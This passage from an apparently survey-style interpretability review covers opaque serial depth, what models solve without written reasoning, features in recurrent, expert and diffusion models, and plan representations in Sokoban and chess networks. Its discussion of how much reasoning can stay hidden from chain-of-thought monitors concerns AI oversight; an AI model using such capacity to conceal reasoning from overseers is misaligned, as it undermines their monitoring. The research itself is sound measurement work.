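### Who decides what is readable?

Opaque serial depth depends on which points in the computation count as readable, which has no formal definition. Brown-Cohen's group suggests checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking only at a given point, or considering what training rewarded. If a model learned to imitate human writing, its text probably means what a person would take it to mean. This is less certain if training rewarded only correct answers, because the model may have learned to use words in ways that people don't. One test is to reword the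 reasoning. If performance drops, the model may have relied on something other than the plain meaning.

Redwood wants a figure that a company can calculate before training, so its rules cover only the architecture and the training method. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human text and the design doesn't turn them into a code for something else. Reasoning that becomes garbled through ordinary training still counts as readable, so a developer could report a low depth for a model whose written reasoning nobody understands.

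This choice matters a lot for text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the draft after each step as readable, so the depth is that of a single step, no matter how many steps the model takes. They admit that the drafts can be poor explanations. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, the reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

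Redwood agrees about diffusion models that pass only tokens from step to step, such as LLaDA and Dream. But DiffusionGemma also passes activation vectors between steps, and some other models revise continuous vectors instead of words. For these models, Redwood multiplies the computation in one step by the number of steps. Redwood also suspects that drafts made only of tokens will be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning, but its measure doesn't account for this.

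### Depth available and depth used

All the figures for real models are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally intractable, so researchers calculate the depth of one circuit and try to reduce it. The automatic calculator overestimates the hand-derived values for Gemma 3 by about 28%.

The bound can also count steps that no hidden reasoning could use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for an open model because each of its 61 layers runs a 100-operation normalisation procedure twice, for a total of 12,200 operations. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers at a time and has no trained parameters. Redwood calls the result a flaw in its own definition.

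A low figure may not offer much protection either. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, who has asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of safety argument. So far they think that a bound on depth has to be very low to rule out much, and that hundreds of layers would make it "a fake bound". The cups and lookups examples support this view, since twelve layers are enough for 1,024 lookups if training finds the pointer method.

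### What models solve without writing

Researchers also test what fits into a forward pass by giving a model tasks and forbidding it to reason in writing. They summarise the results as a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics, and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026), a broader study, estimated 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from under one minute to 62 minutes.

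*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applied the tests from *Think Fast* to Astra and estimated a time horizon of 8 minutes to one hour. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the tests were too easy to show where it starts to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. The range of 8 minutes to one hour depends on this large assumption. A reader objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of two hours or more, and that the data support little beyond "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

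The results by task are more informative than the average. Without written reasoning, Astra correctly answered 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions but solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar but also involve arithmetic. These puzzles often require trying something, following the consequences and going back, so we would expect a model with limited depth to score low. But people solve them faster than many of the tasks Astra got right, so the time people take on a task is a poor guide to how many dependent steps it requires.

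Astra also got every chain of up to ten lookups right, while GPT-5.5 got 63% of them. Ten lookups need only six layers in Hsu and colleagues' construction, and GPT-5.5 presumably has many more, so it probably had enough depth but had not learned to use it reliably.

Adding 500 counting tokens to the question as filler also raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 90%. These tokens carry no results from one pass to the next, so in a standard transformer they add room for parallel work but no depth, like the padding in Svete and colleagues' theorems. Models without written reasoning are therefore limited partly by how much they can compute in parallel.

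Redwood notes that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models, but the cause is not public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post on cache sharing tested this indirectly by having models work through long lists of dependent calculations, such as "b = b − d", without writing out their reasoning. Astra handled about four times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model and seven times as many as GPT-4. After the author removed operations that allowed statistical shortcuts, Astra still led by a factor of about three.

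The author concludes that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for how many steps a model can do without writing them out. The test is small and informal, and it can't distinguish a deeper model from one that uses its depth better. A list of additions and subtractions is a linear recurrence, so a model that has learned to merge steps in pairs could complete sixteen of them in four rounds, rather than the sixteen rounds needed to do them one by one.

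## Where are the features in recurrent, expert and diffusion models?

Recurrent, mixture-of-experts and text diffusion models all have a residual stream, so researchers can apply probes and dictionaries to it as they would in an ordinary transformer. But these models also store information in places that an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

### A state that every token rewrites

A transformer stores a separate key and value for every token it has read. A recurrent layer has a state of fixed size, so everything it remembers has to fit into the same set of numbers. In a DeltaNet, each head's state is a matrix S, which changes at every token:

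Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

The layer computes the key k, the value v and the strength β (here between 0 and 1) from the current activations. I is the identity matrix. The outer product kvᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is kᵢvⱼ. At a later token, the layer reads the state S by computing qᵀS, where q is a query. If the state contained only kvᵀ, the result would be v multiplied by q·k, which measures how well the query matches the key.

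Suppose a key of length one stands for "Vera's city", the state holds "Oslo" under it, and the text now says Vera has moved to Rome. With β = 1, the first term erases whatever was stored under that key and the second writes "Rome". With β = 0.5, a query equal to the key would return half of "Oslo" plus half of "Rome". Anything stored under a key at right angles to this one does not change.

Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a forget gate αₜ between 0 and 1:

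Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

Mamba-2 has a forget gate but no erasing term, so a query for Vera's city would return "Rome" plus a faded "Oslo". The original Mamba gives each channel its own short list of numbers, which fade at different rates depending on the input. RWKV-7 erases and writes much like DeltaNet, but it can use different keys for erasing and writing.

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with Gated DeltaNet layers, each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to each other, so in a long text the stored items must overlap or replace one another. We should therefore expect superposition in the state as well as in the residual stream.

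The state of older recurrent networks was a single vector, which made it easier to inspect. Barez and colleagues recount how Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to follow such a state through a sentence. Others later found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

### Why a vector can't replace a write

A residual-stream sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of vectors, none of which can replace the matrix βkvᵀ that a Gated DeltaNet head adds to its state. A researcher could flatten the state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on it. The dictionary entries would then be the right size, but when reshaped into matrices they usually would not be outer products like βkvᵀ.

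In any outer product with rows (a, b) and (c, d), ad equals bc. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) breaks this rule, so no single key and value can produce it, and it takes at least two writes. If a dictionary entry looked like this, swapping it in for one token's write would insert a mixture that no single token could have written.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a single-author preprint from May, uses a dictionary whose entries, or atoms, are all rank-one matrices, each the outer product of two vectors of 128 numbers. Young trained the dictionary on 5,000 web texts to rebuild the state from a few atoms at a time. At the head Young studied most closely, 316 of the 2,048 atoms were still in use on held-out text. One was active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another on pieces of names the text had just introduced.

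### The replacement test

To test an atom, Young removes the model's own write at a position where the atom is active, inserts the atom at the strength the autoencoder gives it, and lets the forward pass continue. The next-token probabilities should then stay closer to the original ones than if the write is simply deleted or replaced by a random atom. Young measures the distance with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. These are the median distances for one head in each of three layers:

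| Layer | Atom | Deletion | Random atom | Atom closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Across all 4,851 positions, the atom did better than deletion 92.4% of the time, which is good evidence that the atoms capture something about the writes. But doing better than deletion is a weak test. In layers 1 and 17, the median distance with the atom is still more than 70% of the distance with no write. Elsewhere, Young reports median distances below 0.001 for a handful of atoms, so the typical size of the effect is hard to judge.

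It is also unclear how much the rank-one dictionary itself contributes. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the written-out state and replaced each of its entries with the closest outer product. In Gated DeltaNet, these entries beat deletion 91.4% of the time, against 91.3% for the rank-one dictionary's atoms. In Mamba-2, the dictionary's atoms did better, beating deletion 82.9% of the time against 76.3%.

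### Predicting the effect of a write

Because the update is linear in the state, Young can also predict what a small extra write will do. Suppose we add ε·abᵀ to the state, with a in the key's place and b in the value's. Later writes from this layer stay the same, because they depend on inputs from lower layers. Subtracting the original state from the altered one therefore cancels them, and what remains is the extra write, reduced by later gates and erasures. If a is nearly at right angles to the later keys, the erasures hardly matter, and the change in a token's logit is approximately

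ε × G × (a·q) × (b·u),

where G is the product of the forget gates since the write, q is the query that reads the state, and u is the output vector for that token. With ten gates of 0.9, G is about 0.35. If a·q is 0.5, b·u is 2 and ε is 1, the logit rises by about 0.35.

The formula has no fitted parameters, and it explained nearly all the variation in the measured effects, with a median R² of 0.98 across only eight atoms. In a broader test with 2,000 trials, it gave the right direction 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and measured sizes correlated at only 0.16.

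Young also used the formula to steer the model's text by writing a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of a normal write. Tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. These 300 successes account for the entire 25% success rate over all 1,200 trials, so the edit never worked for the other three groups of target tokens.

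### Where WriteSAE fails

The atoms match the model's own writes less closely in larger models. The median cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) is 0.262 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, 0.152 in the 4-billion version and 0.085 in the 27-billion version. At one head of the 4-billion model, atoms beat deletion in 48% of 600 trials, which is chance level, even though that head's dictionary reconstructed the state better than the small model's did. So, as with ordinary sparse autoencoders, good reconstruction does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the pieces the model uses.

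When Young repeated the training from different random starting weights, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared, although the numbers of closely and loosely matching atoms were fairly stable. This makes it risky to treat any particular atom as a feature of the model.

In Mamba-2, replacing a write with an atom still worked better than deleting it at 88% of 2,500 positions, but the logit formula failed and steering had no effect. Young attributes the differences between architectures mainly to the rank of their writes and treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal. That explanation is doubtful because Mamba-2, as usually described, also adds an outer product at each token, and only its forgetting is diagonal. Within each model, atoms that closely matched the writes also did not replace them significantly better than atoms that did not.

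### Transformer methods on recurrent models

Several older methods need no new kind of dictionary. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), by Paulo and colleagues, reports reproducing three results on Mamba and an earlier version of RWKV. Steering vectors, computed from the difference in activations between examples with and without some behaviour, could control the models. The tuned lens, which applies linear probes to intermediate layers, gave sensible predictions of the next token. Probes could also recover the right answer from models trained to give wrong ones. These methods use the vectors that pass between layers, so they can work without revealing what the recurrent state contains.

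Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (September 2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle of Mamba-130m's residual stream and used an existing one for the transformer Pythia-70m. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. They counted 99.98% of the Mamba features as strongly aligned.

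But "strongly aligned" meant a similarity above 0.35, a threshold chosen after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a similarity of 0.35 means they share only about 520. The study had no random baseline to show how high the best of 32,768 candidates would score by chance. An earlier study by J. Wang and others, which used correlations instead, also found broad alignment between Mamba and Pythia, so the general conclusion may still be right.

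Nagaraj and colleagues also hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting in one feature. Their only evidence is one matched pair of features. The Pythia feature responded to line breaks after times in tables, while its Mamba counterpart responded to those times, slashes in web addresses, hyphens and some capital letters. But the Mamba dictionary had only 12,288 entries against Pythia's 32,768, and that difference alone might explain the result.

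Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues tried to improve state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, by multiplying selected activations by two or five (*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, February 2026). To choose the activations, they looked for those that varied most with the input and then checked whether removing them hurt predictions. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task.

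The selection kept 668 of 768 "subspaces" in Mamba-130M, or 87%, so the gain may come from amplifying most of a layer rather than from finding a particular bottleneck. A redesigned Mamba also did better on long texts, but Sunku Mohan and colleagues changed several parts of the architecture at once. The steering results are useful in practice, but they don't show which features the state contains.

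### A feature that only some tokens can reach

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router, which picks the experts for every token and weights their outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so the layer's output is

y = g₁u₁ + … + g₈u₈,

where u₁ to u₈ are the outputs of the chosen experts and the router's weights g₁ to g₈ add up to one. An expert's hidden units are active only for tokens that the router sends to it. If the word "wheel" goes to one expert in a repair manual and another in a recipe for a wheel of cheese, a wheel feature has to exist in both experts or come from somewhere else, such as an earlier layer.

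The choice of experts can carry information. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts out of 128, so in principle the router could distinguish many contexts without any single unit representing them. Routing also complicates interventions. If a researcher removes the wheel direction from the residual stream, the router may pick different experts in later layers, and part of the change in output would then come from the different experts.

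### Are experts more specific than neurons?

Routing might reduce superposition, because an expert that processes fewer kinds of token needs fewer features. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), toy models with experts had more specific units than ordinary toy networks, but the data were synthetic. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They trained probes for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of code, and allowed each probe only a few hidden units. Probes that used a single unit often did almost as well as those that used many in models with experts, but usually not in ordinary models.

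The effect was stronger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which has about one billion active parameters, also did better than the ordinary OLMo model with seven billion, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

However, the test favours models with experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best expert in the whole model for each concept, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, whereas an ordinary model has one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so a unit that separates verbs from nouns among those tokens may not do so across all tokens. The units may well be more specific, but the scores probably overstate the difference.

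Researchers disagree more about what a whole expert does. Some describe experts as specialists in subjects such as biology, and others think that routing mostly follows individual words or syntax. Herbst's group argues that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds more variety within each expert. In both OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the features that predict routing to one expert fell into about 11 separate clusters on average, though they were more closely related than a random set of features. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the activations, which needn't match human categories.

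Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoid choosing categories in advance by training a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output y. Before ReLU, the reading of a dictionary feature is a weighted sum w·y plus a constant b, so it splits exactly into one part per expert:

w·y + b = g₁(w·u₁) + … + g₈(w·u₈) + b.

A dictionary feature is often concentrated in one or two experts. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, while the largest routing weight averaged only 23%. Over many texts, 62% of the features had exactly one expert that supplied at least a fifth of their activation. Zhuo's group also identified experts used mainly for Java code, front-end web code, or geography and weather.

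Zhuo and colleagues' figures imply that each expert is a main contributor to roughly 9,000 features, given about a million dictionary features and 128 experts. Those features can share a theme, but labeling an expert "Java", for example, leaves out most of what it computes.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked individual neurons in six models by how much they added to the layer's output, taking the routing weights into account, and selected the top 6.25% for each domain, such as medicine or code. The selected neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of text from the same domain, compared with 15–24% between different domains. The overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than the choice of experts alone would produce, so the same neurons recur inside the experts too.

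Zhou and colleagues think this may settle much of the dispute. A domain's neurons are concentrated in certain experts, which explains why routing can look specialised, but those experts also contain neurons for other domains. On this evidence, an expert is less specific than its neurons and seldom corresponds to a feature, but it is a useful place to start looking for one.

### Drafts made of words and vectors

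Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and revises all of them over up to 48 steps. Each step is a forward pass in which every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Along with the draft, the model passes on one vector for each position. This vector is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. If a position is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", its vector is

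0.6 × (embedding of "cat") + 0.4 × (embedding of "dog").

So the vector can carry alternatives that a reader of the draft would miss. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vector carries anything else. They kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, and gave all the others the same low score. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. If we count these tokens as readable, the model's opaque serial depth falls from 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model to 1.1 times.

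A list of tokens is readable only if the tokens mean something, so Engels and colleagues checked, for 800 user prompts, whether each token with a probability above 3% appeared within ten positions in the final text. They also accepted tokens with similar embeddings. Over 85% passed, even in the earliest steps. The test is generous, and the tokens that failed could be noise, other phrasings or steps of reasoning. Many of the top eight tokens failed in later steps, when the first had almost all the probability and the other seven meant little.

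A follow-up post, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, finds that keeping only the single most likely token preserves most of the performance, given more steps and gentler settings. With the original settings, cutting the vectors down could make the model repeat one token endlessly, so some of the lost performance came from this repetition rather than from missing information.

The post also describes rare cases in which the model used the alternatives. When asked to name a letter and the one three places later, the model answered "G, J". Adding some probability to "H" at the first position, while keeping "G" the most likely, made "K" more likely at the second. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the model first drafted a sentence about falling leaves and then switched to "All for one and one for all". Removing the second phrase from the vectors while it still ranked second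 could prevent the switch. The alternatives in the vectors affected the output in these cases, but a person could still read the vectors as mixtures of words.

### Readable words in an unclear order

The contents of each draft don't explain how the model reached its answer. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the reasoning. It first wrote 9, then changed this to 8 after filling in the reasoning. Any position can affect any other at the next step, so the order of the text doesn't limit the possible explanations as it does in an ordinary model, where each token can depend only on earlier ones.

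At an earlier step of the same problem, the model's predictions were a mixture of two versions of the sentence, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, which shifted every later token by one place. Engels and colleagues could see both versions in the probabilities, but warn that it may be hard to tell which tokens belong together when the alternatives are longer. In their examples, the model used such mixtures to work out the spacing, and they found no case where it used them to compare two lines of argument.

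Someone who saves only the final text can miss steps that the calculation depended on. In a number sequence where the model had to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3, it sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it.

Automatic monitors that read only the finished text still did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma. This may be partly because the model writes long answers as many blocks of 256 tokens, in order. The researchers' summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, concludes that the model's intermediate values are largely readable but its method remains less transparent than an ordinary language model's.

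The usual tools seem to work inside each forward pass of a diffusion model. In the follow-up post, probes for 56 concepts trained on Gemma largely transferred to DiffusionGemma, as did steering directions and the Jacobian lens. In DiffusionGemma, however, a concept can appear at a position before the word that triggers it, because information also flows backwards through the text. *DLM-Scope* reports that sparse autoencoders can extract interpretable features from diffusion models too.

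These results depend on how developers built DiffusionGemma. They started with a model that already wrote ordinary text, and averaging token embeddings keeps DiffusionGemma's vectors close to words. But models such as CODI pass on vectors that are not clearly mixtures of tokens, so a list of likely words may not capture what they contain.

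## Which networks represent goals and plans?

Suppose a network steers a simulated mouse through mazes. If the cheese is somewhere different in each maze, the network must locate it each time, so this goal may well appear in the activations. If training always rewarded the mouse for reaching the top-right corner, the network never has to work out where to go, so that goal may exist only in the weights, perhaps as a bias towards moving up and right. A plan is a representation of future steps, such as "left, then up twice", that exists before the mouse takes them.

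### Why a constant goal is hard to find

A probe learns from the difference between activations with a property and activations without it. A constant goal offers no such difference. Suppose the goal adds the same vector g to every activation, so that h = g + z, where z varies from maze to maze. Before it becomes a probability, the probe's reading is

w·h + b = w·z + (w·g + b).

The term w·g is the same in every maze, so the constant b can absorb it, whatever g is. If every example has the label "seeks the corner", a probe with w = 0 and a large b gets a perfect score without using the activations. A sparse autoencoder has the same limitation, because the constant c in its reconstruction, Df + c, can absorb g.

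Researchers could create the missing variation by training several networks on different goals, but the same direction may not represent the same thing in each network. They could also edit the weights and observe how the behaviour changes, but they would first need to know which weights to edit.

### Cheese and corners

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with both kinds of goal. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it moves a mouse through mazes that contain cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the fork in the route to the cheese, are correct 82.4%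 of the time about whether the mouse reaches the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it does.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected them by eye and found 11 that were active at the cheese's position. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels also carry a little other information.

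Changing just one of 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to a chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, the mouse followed the path to that square with an average per-step probability of 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

These channels represent where the cheese is. A network that had learned to avoid cheese would need the same information, so the later weights must be what makes this mouse approach the cheese. Mini and colleagues identified circuits for the cheese but found nothing comparable for the corner, the goal that hardly varied in training.

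### What planning needs from an architecture

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The right first push may depend on what happens twenty moves later. To find that out, a network has to compute many steps that build on each other.

A convolution over three-by-three squares passes information only between neighbours. To trace a route of twelve squares from a box to a target, a network needs about twelve such operations in a row, or six if it works from both ends at once. It can have many layers or run a few layers repeatedly. A feedforward network has to finish within its fixed number of layers and start again at the next move, while a recurrent network can keep an unfinished plan in its state and continue it. As with serial depth, the number of operations limits how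 long a plan can be, but having enough of them doesn't mean that training will produce a plan.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) in 2019. It has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs them three times per move, which makes nine layers of sequential computation, and its state carries over to the next move. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good moves but doesn't supply a simulator for trying them out. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This looked like planning, but behaviour alone couldn't show whether it was.

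### Plans in Sokoban agents

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and lets them guide its actions. They trained linear probes on a DRC to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, and the predicted directions mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five moves.

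They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Along the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the state. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the move that leads into it. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way:

| Layer | Agent's route | Same, random direction | Box's route | Same, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
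| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions clearly work better than random ones, although results for the random directions varied widely from one to the next.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, using difficult levels that weren't designed for it. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Using the probe to redirect a box worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any new direction that didn't obviously ruin the level counted. For the agent's own movements, these figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. So the high success rates for the agent's route in the table probably depend on the specially designed levels and on editing many squares at once.

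The 2024 study also explains why the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent seems to have learned to give itself more time to compute.

Recurrence may not be necessary for representing plans. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a ResNet, a feedforward network, also builds up plans in Sokoban layer by layer.

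### Reading a plan without a probe

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. Many of the 96 channels in a DRC's state represent movement of a box or the agent in one direction. If a "box moves right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Editing these channels redirected a box 86.3% of the time and the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. The agent's channels score lower than the box channels because they matter only while the agent isn't pushing a box. The earlier probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

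The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Because the plan has a simple form, the weights that build it can be interpreted too. Some weights start a path at each box and each target, and others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can replace it. When two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The researchers tested this account by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as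 large. With this change, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing the values of several plans. A probe for a plan's value found nothing. The later work suggests that the strength of a path's activation serves much the same function as a value, which a probe for a separate number could easily miss.

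Even this agent has a preference that no activation represents. It loses 0.1 points for each move, so training favours short routes, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. The preference exists only in how the weights make the activations develop, so searching the state for "path length" would not reveal it.

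### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The network chooses a move in one forward pass and stores nothing for the next, so any look-ahead has to happen within its layers.

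In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and white's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, and copied the resulting activation at one square into a run on the original board. They did this for 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't.

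At layer 10, replacing the activation at the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, replacing the activation at the most sensitive square on each board lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe with the same form as this head predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

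Jenner's group examined only one line of play per puzzle, so their results don't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that it does. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh.

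### Habits that resemble plans

A simple habit can make future actions predictable without a plan. If a mouse always keeps its left side to the wall, a probe might predict its next ten turns from a picture of the maze. Comparing a probe on the network's activations with one on the raw input helps, but the first may do better only because the network has computed features of the walls that make the turns easier to predict. Better evidence comes from changing the network's representation of a future step and checking whether the present action changes to suit.

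The Sokoban agents pass this test, and the analysis of their weights shows how the steps fit together. The evidence for Leela is less clear, because its look-ahead depends heavily on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner's group used, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% before the group filtered the puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, and Cruz found that the layer-12 head matters much less in some other types of puzzle. A sceptic could say that the network has learned a collection of tactical patterns, each with its typical follow-up, and so looks ahead in some kinds of position without having a general method for doing so.

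A network can also compute a good plan that its final output doesn't follow. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layer to each earlier layer to see which move it would produce. Using much the same filters as Jenner's group, they collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not, and 23,601 that the network solved. The solutions missing from the final output included some immediate checkmates.

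In these puzzles, the future moves were still readable and affected the output. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Steering the activations away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a tendency toward safe play in the late layers overrides the look-ahead. So finding a plan in the middle of a network doesn't guarantee that the network will carry it out.

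### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but they can choose a word before writing the words that lead up to it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model ended its line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added "green" instead, it wrote one ending in "green".

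The model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the chosen word was shaping the sentence and these entries weren't just a list of available rhymes. At later tokens, a transformer can retrieve such a choice from the position where it was made, so it doesn't have to choose again for each word. However, the study covers only a short plan in a task that strongly favours planning.

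### Gradient descent inside attention

Some networks do a simple form of learning within a forward pass. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) studies transformers that are given a list of examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and a new input x, and must predict the matching y. The examples in each list follow a linear rule, y = Wx, and W differs between lists.

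An ordinary program could start with W = 0 and improve it by gradient descent on the squared error. With a learning rate of η, the first step predicts

(η/N) × [y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)].

Linear attention skips the step that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one, so it computes a sum of value × (key·query). If the keys are the example inputs, the values are their y's scaled by η/N, and the query is x, this sum is identical to the gradient descent formula, so one layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent.

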